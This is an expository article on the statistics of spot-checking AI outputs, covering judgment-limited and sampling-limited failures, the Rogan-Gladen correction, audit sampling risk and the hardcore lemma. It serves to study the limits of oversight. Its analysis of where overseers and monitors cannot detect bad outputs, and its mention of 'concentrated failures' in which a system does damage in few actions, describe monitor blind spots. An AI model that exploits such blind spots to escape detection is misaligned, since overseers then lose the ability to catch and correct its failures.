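# Judgment-limited and sampling-limited failures in spot-checking AI systems

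## Two ways a spot-check can miss a failure

In a spot-check of an AI system, an overseer judges each output in a random sample as good or bad. The results are evidence about the outputs nobody reviewed. The method suits systems that produce too much to review in full, such as a model that writes thousands of code changes a week or an assistant that answers millions of questions. Factory inspectors and company auditors have long used the same method.

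A clean spot-check does not prove that the system is sound. The sample may have contained bad outputs that the overseer could not recognize, which is a judgment-limited failure. Or the inputs that trigger bad outputs may be so rare that the sample contained none, which is a sampling-limited failure. These are descriptive names, not established terms.

Suppose an AI tool submits changes to a software project, and one change in ten contains a security flaw that the reviewer has never learned to recognize. If she reads 1,000 changes, she will see about 100 flawed ones, but she will approve or reject them for reasons unrelated to the flaw. Reading more changes won't help her catch it. Now suppose an assistant gives a plainly dangerous answer to one input in a million. Anyone who saw that answer would object to it, but a reviewer who reads 1,000 answers has about one chance in a thousand of seeing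 it, and more expertise won't improve those odds.

Alignment researchers make a related distinction between "auditing failures", in which the audit examines bad behaviour but does not identify it as bad, and "concentrated failures", in which a system does its damage in so few actions, or so quickly, that the audit does not reach them in time. The "low-stakes" assumption, also from alignment research, is that no small number of decisions matters much, so only average behaviour over long periods counts.

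### Base rate, catch rate and false alarms

A spot-check samples n outputs. An overseer (or judge), which can be a person, model or procedure with limited time and ability, labels each output good or bad. A "bad" label is called a flag.

The base rate p is the share of all outputs, under a given input distribution, that are bad, whatever the overseer thinks of them. Code with the hole counts as bad even if the overseer believes it is fine. Because p depends on the input distribution, a check on test prompts gives evidence about p on test prompts, and p in ordinary use may be quite different.

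The overseer's catch rate s is the probability that the overseer flags an output given that it is bad, and the false-alarm rate φ is the probability of a flag given that the output is good. Both rates are needed to assess an overseer, since one who flags everything has a perfect catch rate but is useless. The difference between them, J = s − φ, is the overseer's advantage. It equals 1 for a perfect judge. At J = 0, bad and good outputs are equally likely to be flagged, so the flags carry no information about which outputs are bad. Epidemiologists use the same quantities for medical tests, where s is called sensitivity, 1 − φ is called specificity, and J is called Youden's index.

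A flag comes either from a bad output that the overseer caught or from a good output that the overseer wrongly suspected. The expected share of flags in the sample, q, is therefore

q = ps + (1 − p)φ = φ + pJ.

Bad outputs affect the flag rate only through the product pJ. If J is zero, the flag rate is φ whatever the value of p. If p is one in a million, the flag rate is so close to φ that no sample of ordinary size could show the difference. The two cases look the same in a single set of results. Increasing n helps only in the second case, because a larger sample eventually includes the one-in-a-million output. When J is zero, a larger sample only adds more uninformative flags.

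### The chance of catching at least one bad output

On each draw the system yields a bad output with probability p, and the overseer then flags it with probability s. Each review therefore has a probability ps of producing a true flag, meaning a flag on an output that is in fact bad. If the reviews are independent, the probability that n of them produce no true flag is (1 − ps)^n, and the probability of at least one is

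1 − (1 − ps)^n.

For 95% detection, (1 − ps)^n must equal 0.05. When ps is small, (1 − ps)^n is approximately e^(−nps), so nps must be about ln 20, or 2.996. The required sample size n is therefore about 3/(ps), or 4.6/(ps) for 99% detection.

For the assistant, p = 10⁻⁶, so the rule gives about 3 million reviews even with an overseer who never misses a failure (s = 1). A sample of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of containing the failure. Improving the overseer can't lower the 3 million, because s is already at its maximum. The remaining options are to make the failure more common in the sample or to use low-probability estimation, which tries to estimate the rate of a behaviour too rare to appear in random samples.

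A middle case is a failure with p = 10⁻³ and an overseer who catches one bad output in ten. Here ps = 10⁻⁴, and the rule gives about 30,000 reviews. That sample would contain about 30 bad outputs, of which the overseer would flag three. A perfect overseer would need only 3,000 reviews. Better judgment can substitute for more sampling here, since doubling s has the same effect as doubling the sample, but only until s reaches 1.

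The formula in the middle case also assumes that the overseer has an independent one-in-ten chance of catching each bad output she reviews. That is reasonable if she misses things through haste, but wrong if all the bad outputs share one flaw that she either knows how to spot or does not. If a catch rate of 0.1 means a 10% chance that she knows the flaw, then 30,000 reviews give roughly a 10% chance of detection instead of 95%, and further reviews add nothing. An average catch rate measured over many kinds of flaw can hide this problem. For the flaws she does not know how to spot, the failure is judgment-limited whatever the average is.

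The code reviewer's expected number of flags does not depend on p if she flags flawed and sound changes at the same rate. Let p = 0.1 and s = φ = 0.05, so that she flags one change in twenty for reasons unrelated to the security flaw, such as clumsy naming or a missing test. In 1,000 reviews she sees about 100 flawed changes and flags five of them, along with about 45 of the 900 sound ones, for a total of about 50. If the tool had produced no flawed changes, she would still have flagged about 50. Chance alone moves the count by about seven in either direction. If she had caught a quarter of the flaws with the same false-alarm rate, she would have raised about 70 flags, and a project manager who knew her usual rate would have had reason to investigate.

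Yet the detection formula correctly gives a 99.3% chance of at least one true flag in those 1,000 reviews. About five of the 50 flags are on flawed changes, but nobody can tell which ones. One in ten of her flagged changes is flawed, the same share as in the whole stream, so giving a better reviewer those 50 changes would be no more useful than giving that reviewer 50 chosen at random.

So the 3/(ps) rule applies only where someone can confirm a flag once the overseer has raised it. This is often realistic. For example, a reviewer who suspects a security hole can find out whether it is real by trying to exploit it. But confirmation can still be a burden when failures are rare. Even with φ at 0.001, the 3 million reviews of the assistant would produce about 3,000 false alarms along with the roughly three real failures.

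If nobody can confirm individual flags, the only evidence of a failure is the total number of flags, which has to rise detectably above the usual number of false alarms. Bad outputs add npJ flags on average, while the total fluctuates by about √(nφ(1 − φ)), where φ is the false-alarm rate. For the addition to be twice the fluctuation, n has to be about 4φ(1 − φ)/(pJ)². If the overseer in the middle case has a false-alarm rate of 0.05, J is also 0.05, and the requirement rises from 30,000 reviews to about 76 million, even if φ is known exactly.

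### Estimating the base rate from flawed judgments

An auditor may want to know how common bad outputs are, and not merely whether there are any. The raw flag rate is a poor answer because it mixes caught failures with false alarms. Solving q = φ + pJ for p gives a corrected estimate:

p = (q − φ)/(s − φ).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for screening tests in epidemiology. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it in the same way and explain that it breaks down when s equals φ, because the denominator is zero and every possible prevalence is consistent with the same rate of positive tests. A judge who does worse than chance, with s below φ, is less of a problem because the verdicts still carry information, and the formula works if the auditor knows both s and φ.

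*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposed the same correction for tests in which one AI model grades another's answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about the correction's accuracy in large samples, provided J is not zero.

How large a sample the correction needs follows from its variance. When s and φ are known, the variance is

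q(1 − q)/(nJ²).

Because J is squared, the required sample size n rises quickly as J falls. Suppose the auditor wants a standard error of 0.05, which is fairly coarse, and q is near one half. Then q(1 − q) is about 0.25, the target variance is 0.0025, and n has to be about 100/J².

| Advantage J | Reviews needed for a standard error of 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 |
| 0.02 | 250,000 |
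| 0 | no number is enough |

An overseer with J = 0.02 is barely better than chance, but averaging a quarter of a million judgments would in principle reduce the noise enough to detect the signal. At J = 0 the judgments contain no signal, so collecting more of them doesn't help.

All of this assumes the auditor knows s and φ. In practice someone has to estimate them by showing the overseer m outputs already known to be bad and r known to be good. Rogan and Gladen's full variance has two further terms for the error in these estimates, s(1 − s)p²/(mJ²) and φ(1 − φ)(1 − p)²/(rJ²). Neither term contains n, so a larger spot-check does not shrink them.

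In a medical example, Edwards and colleagues use a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants tested positive on a rapid HIV test, a raw rate of 5.3%. An earlier validation study put the test's sensitivity, s, at 0.941 and its specificity at 0.969, so J was 0.91, which is very good. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. About four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the false-positive rate, φ, because the validation study included only 32 people without HIV. Even with unlimited survey participants, the standard error would still have been about 3.3 points. This problem is worst when p is low, as it is in audits of AI systems for uncommon failures, because most flags are then false alarms and an error in φ shifts the estimate by almost the same amount.

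The correction gives an impossible, negative estimate of p when the observed flag rate is below φ. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a classifier that decides whether pairs of items from different reviewers of a scientific paper are similar. Its catch rate was 0.871, from 61 of 70 known similar pairs, and its specificity was 0.968, from 91 of 94 known dissimilar pairs. Whenever the classifier's rate of positives fell below its false-alarm rate of 0.032, the researchers set the corrected estimate to zero. This convention is sensible, but a zero set this way is weak evidence that the true rate is zero.

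The same work depends on the assumption, stated in its limitations section, that the classifier's error rates are constant across all 65,704 pairs. There is direct evidence that such rates can shift for AI systems. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two AI judges grade two smaller models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-subject knowledge test. On mathematics, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.397 for Gemma 3 12B's answers and 0.516 for Qwen 2.5 7B's. On biology, its J was 0.094 for Gemma, with a 95% interval from −0.056 to 0.247, and 0.382 for Qwen. The interval for Gemma includes zero, so the corrected estimate of Gemma's accuracy was useless, with an interval that covered most of the range from 0 to 1.

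The results were worse when Fiedler calibrated the judge once and used the same error rates for both models. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen on the biology questions, but the corrected comparison put it 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49 points behind, which excluded the true difference. J therefore depends on the outputs being judged as well as on the overseer, and an overseer calibrated on last year's system may go wrong in the same way on this year's. Neither of Fiedler's judges is among the strongest current models, and the results cover only a few subjects of one benchmark, so they don't show how good the best AI judges are.

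Fiedler also examines PPI++, an estimator that behaves better at low J. It combines the judge's labels with a smaller set of true labels for the same system, and as J approaches zero, it reduces the weight on the judge's labels until only the true labels count. This remedy works by disregarding the overseer, so the information has to come from someone or something with better judgment.

### Knowing the rate without knowing the culprits

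An auditor can estimate p well even when each individual verdict is unreliable. Suppose the overseer with J = 0.02 has s = 0.51 and φ = 0.49, and half of the system's outputs are bad. After 250,000 reviews, the auditor knows the base rate to within about ten percentage points. But a flag raises the probability that a given output is bad only from 50% to 51%. The auditor can therefore report with some confidence that many outputs are bad, but can't reliably tell which ones.

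*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the standard formula behind that 51%. The formula calculates the positive predictive value, the probability that an item is truly positive given that the test is positive. In the present notation, it is ps/(ps + (1 − p)φ), or ps/q.

By the same formula, even a good overseer's flags can be mostly false alarms when failures are rare. With s = 0.9, φ = 0.05 and p = 0.001, J is a strong 0.85, but fewer than 2% of flags fall on bad outputs. An unflagged output has only about a one in 10,000 chance of being bad, but most of that reassurance comes from the low failure rate, since 999 outputs in 1,000 were good before the overseer looked.

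A failure rate may be enough to choose between two systems or to decide whether one is fit for release. But an auditor who wants to block a particular code change, or to collect bad outputs so that developers can train the system not to produce them, needs verdicts on individual outputs, and averaging over a large sample does not improve those verdicts.

### Sampling risk and nonsampling risk in financial auditing

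Financial auditors have made the same distinction for decades. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies. Its standard on audit sampling, *AS 2315*, divides the uncertainty of an audit into sampling risk and nonsampling risk. Sampling risk is the risk that an auditor reaches a different conclusion by testing a sample than he would by applying the same test to every item. It falls as the sample grows. Nonsampling risk covers all other uncertainty in the audit.

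The PCAOB's category of nonsampling risk includes choosing an unsuitable procedure. For instance, asking customers to confirm the debts on a company's books cannot reveal debts that the company never recorded. The category also includes the risk that the auditor will not recognise a misstatement in a document he examines, which would make the procedure "ineffective even if he were to examine all items". This is essentially a judgment-limited failure. Nonsampling risk is broader, however, because it is a residual category that also covers clerical slips and badly chosen tests.

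In *Sampling Risk vs. Nonsampling Risk in the Auditor's Logic Process* (1978), the accounting professor William Felix complained that the two risks were being confused. He observed that auditors who had computed a 95% confidence interval often wrote in their working papers that they were 95% confident the accounts were fairly stated. The interval covers only the risk of an unrepresentative sample. When Felix questioned audit staff about the evidence in general, they could discuss its other weaknesses well, but when they were shown a confidence interval, they developed what he called a "number fixation".

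Felix's worked case is close to a spot-check of an AI system. A utility company with about 526,000 customers had botched the move of its accounts to a new computer system, and the records were full of errors. The auditors wrote to a sample of customers and asked them to confirm their balances. From about 650 residential accounts, they estimated a residential total of $6,944,389, give or take $138,383. The company's books showed $6,955,542, well within that range. He put the remaining sampling risk, the chance that the books were materially wrong but the sample happened not to reveal it, at about 0.0001%.

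He then listed the questions that remained despite this number. Had the auditors found the errors they expected, given what they knew about the botched conversion? If not, could the confirmation letters have revealed them at all? The auditors themselves thought residential customers were not especially good at understanding such requests. In spot-check terms, the 0.0001% measures how well the sample represents the population and gives no information about s.

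### How far the auditors' optimism carries over

The PCAOB states in AS 2315 that adequate planning and supervision, together with proper conduct of a firm's practice, can reduce nonsampling risk "to a negligible level". If the same were true of AI outputs, good management could make judgment-limited failures negligible, and an auditor could concentrate on sample size.

There is reason to doubt the claim even in auditing. The SEC's *Proposed Rules on a Firm's System of Quality Control* (2024), a notice from the US securities regulator, sets out the PCAOB's case for stricter quality control. Inspectors found that in about 40% of the listed-company audits they reviewed in 2022, the auditor had not gathered enough appropriate evidence to support the opinion. That was six percentage points more than in 2021 and eleven more than in 2020. The figure covers only the audits that inspectors reviewed,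 and it does not measure how often auditors overlooked a misstatement in front of them. But it suggests that the planning and supervision that the claim depends on are often missing.

The PCAOB has nevertheless kept the claim. It used the 40% figure to justify a rulemaking that also revised the paragraph on nonsampling risk, but the sentence about a negligible level is almost unchanged in the PCAOB's *Quality Control Standard (QC 1000)* (2024). As of September, the new wording was still due to take effect on 15 December 2026, according to Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Amendments to Quality Control Standard* (2026).

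Read charitably, the claim is about what good practice can achieve. It then relies on the fact that a competent auditor with enough time can usually recognise a misstatement in accounts. Accounting rules define what counts as a misstatement, and auditors can check the books against outside evidence such as shipping records, later payments and customers' replies. When auditors miss something, the usual explanations are haste, inexperience or a badly chosen test, all of which a supervisor can address.

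Some AI outputs are like accounts in this respect. A reviewer can run code against a good set of tests or check a quotation against its source, and recognising the assistant's dangerous answer took no special skill. The auditors' optimism is about right for such outputs, and an organisation that plans its reviews well can bring s close to 1.

It does not carry over to outputs whose flaws the overseer is unable to recognise. The code reviewer in the first example missed the flaw without being careless, and a supervisor who knows no more about it than she does will approve her work. Planning helps only if it brings in a person or tool that can detect the flaw. To show that nonsampling risk is negligible, an auditor also has to estimate s, which requires examples of bad outputs that somebody has already identified. Such examples exclude the flaws that nobody can recognise, so the measured catch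 rate will be too high.

Even capable human reviewers can be reliable on most of a stream and poor on part of it. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of fault detection in industrial machinery, applies Rogan and Gladen's correction to human reviews of recordings. The false-alarm rate was 0.579 in a blind test on hard cases. The study assumes a rate between 0.05 and 0.10 for recordings that have clearly audible signatures or are ordinary and normal. It therefore corrects each pool of recordings separately, which is possible only where the reviewer does better than chance within that pool.

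An overall figure for J can hide a pool of outputs on which the overseer does no better than chance. Suppose that an overseer has s = 0.9 and φ = 0.05 on four fifths of outputs and judges the remaining fifth at chance, with bad outputs equally common in both groups. Calibration on the mixture gives s = 0.82, φ = 0.14 and J = 0.68, even though J is zero on the hard fifth. Better supervision may shrink that fifth. The hardcore lemma of complexity theory gives conditions under which such a region must exist for every judge of limited ability.

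## Regions where a limited judge does no better than chance

The hardcore lemma, which Russell Impagliazzo proved in 1995, comes from complexity theory, the study of what computations can achieve with limited resources. It concerns judges of limited power who try to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an output is bad. If every such judge gets at least a certain share of the answers wrong, then there is a single, sizeable set of cases on which all of them do about as well as a coin toss.

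It is not obvious that one set of inputs should be hard for every judge, because different judges may err on different inputs, as *The sample complexity of smooth boosting* (Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues, 2024) points out. For example, one code reviewer might overlook memory errors while another overlooks weak encryption.

### The statement and an example

Let x be an output of the AI system, drawn from the same distribution as the spot-check samples, and let g(x) be its true label, bad or good. A judge f is any rule that gives each output a label f(x). F is a class of judges, such as all circuits (networks of simple logical operations) up to a certain size. F′ is a larger class whose members can combine the labels given by several judges from F.

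Suppose that every judge in F′ mislabels at least a share δ of the outputs:

Pr[f(x) ≠ g(x)] ≥ δ for every f in F′.

The largest δ for which this holds is the hardness of the question for F′. By the lemma, there is then a set H that makes up a share 2δ of all outputs and satisfies

Pr[f(x) = g(x), given that x is in H] ≤ 1/2 + ε for every f in F.

H is a hardcore region, and 2δ is its density. The margin ε can be arbitrarily small, but a smaller ε requires a larger class F′ in the assumption. Impagliazzo's own proof gave a region of density δ. According to *Distribution-Specific Agnostic Boosting* (2009), he asked whether 2δ was possible, and Thomas Holenstein was the first to achieve it, in work published in 2005. The proofs actually produce a weighting that includes some outputs only partly. One can usually turn it into an ordinary set by including each output at random, with probability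 proportional to its weight.

Suppose every judge in F′ has an error rate of at least 5%. The hardcore region then takes up 10% of the outputs, so a spot-check of 1,000 outputs contains about 100 from the region. An overseer who belongs to F labels only about 50 of those 100 correctly, which is a judgment-limited failure. She may label the other 900 almost perfectly, and her overall accuracy of about 95% doesn't show where the errors are.

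About half of the outputs in the region are bad. If 60% were bad, a judge who flagged everything would be right 60% of the time there, and if 60% were good, so would a judge who flagged nothing. Any reasonable class F includes both judges. The region's share of all outputs therefore cannot be much larger than twice the base rate. When exactly half of the outputs in the region are bad, a judge's accuracy there is 1/2 + J/2, so the advantage J is at most 2ε. With ε = 0.01, J is at most 0.02. At J = 0.02, an auditor needs about 250,000 reviews for even a coarse estimate of the base rate, and all of them would have to come from inside the region.

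A small region can also make a question about a whole batch of outputs hard to answer. *Average-Case Complexity*, a survey of the field, presents Impagliazzo's use of the lemma to prove a result of this kind, Yao's XOR lemma. Suppose a judge has to decide whether the number of bad outputs in a batch of 50 is odd or even. If even one of the 50 lies in the region, the judge can do little better than guess, because changing that output's label changes the answer. If the region contains 10% of outputs, a batch of 50 has only about a 1 in 200 chance of avoiding it. So a judge can be 95% accurate on each output and still be close to chance on whether the number of bad ones is odd or even.

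### Why the density is 2δ

As Kumar (2025) explains in *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma*, the lemma is simple arithmetic for a single judge. If a judge mislabels 5% of outputs, combining those outputs with an equal number that the judge labels correctly gives a set of density 10% on which the judge is right exactly half the time. The difficult part is showing that one set of this size can work for every judge in F.

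No proof could guarantee a region with density above δ/(1/2 − ε), where δ is the overall error of the best judge in F. Every judge in F is wrong at least 1/2 − ε of the time on the region, so a region of density ρ adds at least ρ(1/2 − ε) to each judge's overall error, and for the best judge this can't exceed δ. For δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 10.2%. A density of 2δ corresponds to a judge that makes all its mistakes by guessing inside the region.

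Gopalan, Prabhakaran and Tankala (2026), in *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels*, describe the same fact in terms of noise. If we replace the true labels outside the region with coin tosses and keep the labels inside it, no judge in F can tell the full list of labels from a purely random one. In the 5% example, this means randomizing 90% of the labels, which changes about 45% of them. Harder questions need less noise to make their answers look random, while a question the judges can answer perfectly needs every label randomized.

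### Committees of weak judges

The lemma also has an either-or form, which Gopalan and colleagues state for any class of judges and any distribution of outputs. At least one of the following is true:

- A committee of about log(1/δ)/ε² judges from F, which flags an output when enough of its members do, is right on at least a share 1 − δ of outputs.
- There is a hardcore region of density at least 2δ, on which no judge in F is right more than 1/2 + ε of the time.

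Suppose three judges each mislabel a tenth of the outputs, and no two mislabel the same output. Every output then has at least two correct verdicts, so a majority vote is always right. There is also no hardcore region, because on any set of outputs at least one judge is right at least two thirds of the time. Now suppose all three judges mislabel the same tenth. Their majority vote is wrong on that tenth too. Adding another tenth that they all label correctly gives a hardcore region of density 20%, on which each judge is right half the time.

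The general proof uses boosting, a machine learning method that combines many slightly useful rules into one accurate rule. Suppose there is no hardcore region, so that on any sizeable set some judge in F beats chance by ε. Boosting first weights all outputs equally and picks a judge that beats chance on them. It then reduces the weight of the outputs that judge labelled correctly and picks another judge that beats chance under the new weights. It repeats this step, always giving full weight to outputs that the committee of judges chosen so far gets wrong and little weight to those it gets right by a wide margin. Each new judge therefore adds correct votes mostly where the committee lacks them.

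As long as the committee is wrong on at least a share δ of outputs, those outputs keep their full weight, so the weighting has density at least δ. By assumption, another judge in F then beats chance on that weighting. A standard calculation shows that this process must end, at which point the committee is wrong on less than a share δ of outputs. So if no committee is that accurate, the procedure must reach a weighting on which no judge in F beats chance. This weighting is the hardcore region. This simple version of the argument gives density δ, and reaching 2δ takes more care. According to Blanc and colleagues, all known proofs of the lemma fit the boosting framework.

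For an audit, the either-or form separates errors that reviewers can correct for one another from errors they cannot. A suitable vote among reviewers who make different mistakes may remove most of the error, even when each reviewer is only slightly better than chance, but adding reviewers who make the same mistakes doesn't help. The proof chooses each new reviewer based on which outputs the current ones got wrong, so an audit can't follow the same procedure without true labels.

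### The gap between the two classes

The lemma assumes that the question is hard for the stronger class F′, but the region it gives is one where only judges in F are guaranteed to do no better than chance. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, log(1/δ)/ε² is about 300, ignoring a constant factor. So if the question is 5% hard for circuits of some size, the lemma gives a region where circuits a few hundred times smaller do no better than chance. An organisation whose strongest judges are stuck at 5% error therefore cannot conclude that there is a region where those same judges only guess.

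Blanc and colleagues showed that a loss in circuit size by a factor of about ε² is unavoidable, so better proofs won't remove this gap. Kumar later gave a shorter argument that covers more cases. Blanc and colleagues begin with judges that can read only part of their input, which is a fair model of a reviewer short of time. Suppose an output has k yes-or-no features and is bad if most of them are present. A judge who reads only half the features is right less than 80% of the time. Yet on every set that contains a fixed share of all outputs, some judge who reads only one feature beats chance by an amount proportional to 1/√k.

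With 10,000 features, 1/√k is 0.01. So a question can be hard for a judge who reads 5,000 features even though there is no large region where all one-feature judges are exactly at chance. In this example, a vote among 10,000 one-feature judges, one for each feature, would be right every time. Judges with a tiny advantage inside a region can therefore be useful together. The lemma implies only that each single judge from F is at chance there, not that a committee is.

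### Multicalibration

This version of the lemma shows that the region exists but gives no way to locate it. A stronger version addresses this with multicalibration, an idea from research on the fairness of risk scores.

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for her other forecasts. She can be calibrated over all days but still be wrong within groups of days. If she always forecasts 30%, and it rains on 40% of days on the coast and 20% of days inland, she may be calibrated overall even though her forecasts are too low for the coast and too high for inland areas.

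One remedy is multiaccuracy, which requires the forecaster's average forecast in each group to match how often it rains there. But if the chance of rain on the coast is 40% every day, she could meet this requirement by forecasting 20% on a random half of the days and 60% on the rest. Multicalibration is stricter and requires her to be calibrated within each group. It has to rain on about 20% of the coastal days when she forecasts 20%, and her random forecasts fail this test because it rains on about 40% of those days.

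Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum introduced multicalibration in 2018 so that a risk score, such as the estimated chance that a borrower will repay a loan, would mean the same thing in many overlapping groups of people. In a spot-check, the score h(x) is the estimated probability that an output is bad, and the groups are the sets of outputs that the various judges in F would flag. With g(x) equal to 1 for a bad output and 0 for a good one, and f(x) equal to 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise, the requirement is

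|E[f(x)(g(x) − h(x)), given that h(x) = v]| ≤ ε for every judge f in F and every score v.

About 30% of the outputs with a score of 0.3 are bad. If a judge in F flags a sizable share of these outputs, about 30% of the flagged ones are bad too, so the judge's flag adds almost no information for an auditor who already knows the score.

Scores with this property exist for any question, although the property may fail for scores that very few outputs receive. An algorithm can compute them by combining a limited number of verdicts from judges in F. Most scores lie near 0 or 1 when the judges are good at a question, and more lie in between when they are poor at it.

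### A hardcore region in every piece

Outputs can be divided into pieces by grouping those with the same score. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, use this partition to strengthen the hardcore lemma. For each piece P, let b_P be the share of bad outputs or the share of good outputs in P, whichever is smaller. They prove that a simple computation can divide the outputs into about 1/ε pieces such that every large enough piece contains a hardcore region that makes up a fraction 2b_P of it. No judge in F is right on that region more than 1/2 + ε/(2b_P(1 − b_P)) of the time. Unlike the original lemma, this result does not assume that the question is hard.

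Someone who knows the true labels can easily describe the region. If 30% of the outputs in a piece are bad, the region consists of all the bad outputs and a random three sevenths of the good ones. The two kinds are then equally common and together fill 60% of the piece. The judges in F could hardly tell bad from good in the whole piece, and discarding good outputs at random does not make it any easier. If half of the outputs are bad, no good ones need to be discarded and the region is the entire piece.

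The multicalibration condition also limits the advantage J directly. Within a piece where a share v of outputs is bad, the expectation in the condition works out to v(1 − v)J, where J is the judge's advantage in that piece. J therefore cannot exceed ε/(v(1 − v)), in the whole piece as well as in the region inside it. For ε = 0.01, this gives:

| Share of the piece that is bad | Share of the piece in the hardcore region | Largest possible J in the piece |
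|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0.04 |
| 30% | 60% | 0.05 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.21 |
| 1% | 2% | no useful limit |

In a piece that is about half bad, nearly every output is in the hardcore region. A computation slightly stronger than the judges can determine which piece an output belongs to, so it can identify outputs on which the judges' verdicts are barely better than chance. It still can't tell which of those outputs are bad, but an auditor who knows the verdicts are unreliable can, for instance, pass the outputs to a better judge.

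In a piece where 5% of outputs are bad, the computation can identify the piece but not the hardcore region inside it, because choosing the right tenth of the piece requires the true labels. The limit on J is also much looser in such a piece, and a J of 0.21 would be quite useful in a large audit. When only 1% of outputs are bad, the guarantee rules nothing out unless ε is much smaller. The partition is therefore most informative where about half the outputs are bad, and much less informative about the rare failures that many audits look for.

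The auditor also needs a way to construct the partition. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan study how hard it is to compute once somebody has it, but set aside the problem of learning it. The usual methods learn multicalibrated scores from examples with true labels, including examples from the pieces where the judges can't supply those labels. An auditor could build the partition from past outputs whose faults came to light later. Without such a source of labels, the auditor can't construct the partition, even though it exists.

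### A correction to the cost

The partition version implies the original lemma. A judge that guesses the more common label in each piece has an error equal to the average of b_P over the pieces, weighted by their size. This judge belongs to F′ because the partition is simple to compute. So if every judge in F′ errs on at least a fraction δ of outputs, this average is at least δ, and the regions in the pieces together make up at least a fraction 2δ of all outputs, apart from small corrections.

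Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026), in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, found two problems with this derivation as the 2024 paper presented it. One is that it combined the regions by choosing a piece at random according to its size, then choosing an output at random from the region inside that piece. Suppose two pieces are the same size, one 50% bad and the other 5% bad. Their regions fill 100% and 10% of them, or 55% of all outputs. The method draws from each region half the time, so it is ten times as likely to pick any given output in the small region as one in the large region. The resulting distribution has a density of only 10%. Taking the union of the two regions avoids the problem.

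The other problem is the number of calls the stronger computation has to make to judges in F. The 2024 paper gave a figure of about 1/(ε²δ²) for a region of full density 2δ. That figure appears to be wrong for this route, which needs about 1/(ε¹²δ⁶) calls. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and again ignoring constant factors, the first formula gives 40,000 calls and the second gives about 6 × 10¹⁹.

The 2026 paper also recovers the lower figure with less computation, because it does not require full multicalibration. The scores only need to be calibrated over all outputs and satisfy a weighted form of multiaccuracy, in which outputs with scores near 1/2 count for more. Calibration ensures the region has density 2δ, and weighted multiaccuracy ensures no judge in F beats chance on it by more than ε. Impagliazzo's boosting proof needed about the same number of calls for a region half as dense.

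It is less clear how small the committee can be at full density. Gopalan and colleagues state the lemma with density 2δ and a committee of only log(1/δ)/ε² judges. But Casacuberta and colleagues write in the 2026 paper that the proofs with that many judges do not give the full density, and Kumar notes that Holenstein's version needs a larger committee.

### Applying the lemma to people

The either-or form of the theorem holds for any collection of functions, not only circuits, so it can apply to a fixed panel of people. Suppose twelve reviewers judge a fixed archive of outputs, and each would always give the same output the same label. Then either some weighted vote among the twelve is right on at least 1 − δ of the archive, or there is a region of density 2δ on which none of them is right more than 1/2 + ε of the time. The multicalibration results also allow some inconsistency, since a judge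 may flag an output with a fixed probability.

For a small panel, though, the theorem implies little. If all twelve reviewers approve every code change that has a certain flaw, the region may consist of those changes and an equal number that the panel labelled correctly. We can't infer from this how a thirteenth reviewer would do, because that reviewer may know about the flaw.

An AI model judging with fixed instructions and no randomness fits the mathematics well, because it is a function from outputs to labels. Gopalan and colleagues give machine learning models of a given architecture as an example of a class. The assumption about hardness is more difficult to justify. If the best judge that an auditor has tried errs on 5% of outputs, then δ is at most 5% for any class that includes that judge. It could be far lower, because an untried judge or committee may do better. To show that δ is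 at least 5%, someone would have to rule out every judge in F′, and complexity theorists can rarely do this for a specific question. Blanc and colleagues used a counting argument, which proves that hard questions exist without producing one. A measured error rate therefore does not guarantee a hardcore region of any particular size.

The region also depends on the class of judges and on the distribution of outputs. A tool that runs code may detect a flaw that people cannot see by reading the code. A region that contains 10% of outputs on test prompts may contain 1% or 50% in ordinary use, and an update to the system may change it altogether.

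The lemma is only an analogy when applied to a broad class of people, such as all competent reviewers with ten minutes per output, although this is the use auditors would most like to make of it. Nobody has specified such a class as a set of functions, and reviewers don't behave like fixed functions, because they learn from one output to the next, ask colleagues and look things up. The larger class F′ has no natural human counterpart either, since a judge who combines thousands of ten-minute verdicts by a formula is quite different from one reviewer with a whole afternoon. Experiments are needed to find out whether reviewers' mistakes mostly cancel in a vote or mostly coincide, and the answer may depend on whether the reviewers trained together.

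## How the rate of bad outputs limits the size of an unjudgeable region

About half the outputs in a hardcore region are bad, so the region can be at most about twice as common as bad outputs overall. When bad outputs are rare enough, the region is too rare to appear in a sample, and the overseer never has the chance to misjudge it. This argument is a short derivation from the hardcore lemma, not a published result about audits.

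### The judge who approves everything

A judge who approves every output without reading it is wrong only about the bad ones, so her error rate is exactly p, the rate of bad outputs. Any reasonable class of judges includes her, so the hardness δ of identifying bad outputs can't exceed p. If one output in a thousand is bad, δ is at most 0.1%.

She also limits the region's density ρ. She is wrong about at least 1/2 − ε of the region, and she is wrong only about bad outputs, so the bad outputs in the region make up at least ρ(1/2 − ε) of all outputs. Since bad outputs make up only p in total,

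ρ ≤ p/(1/2 − ε).

The bound on the region's size is 2.04p for ε = 0.01 and 2.5p for ε = 0.1. With p = 0.1, as for the flawed code changes, a hardcore region could cover up to about a fifth of the stream. With p = 10⁻⁷, it could cover up to about two outputs in ten million. A spot-check of 1,000 outputs would then have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of including an output from a region that size, and a 95% chance would require checking about 15 million outputs. If p is below about 1/(2n), a sample of n outputs will contain, on average, less than one output from the region.

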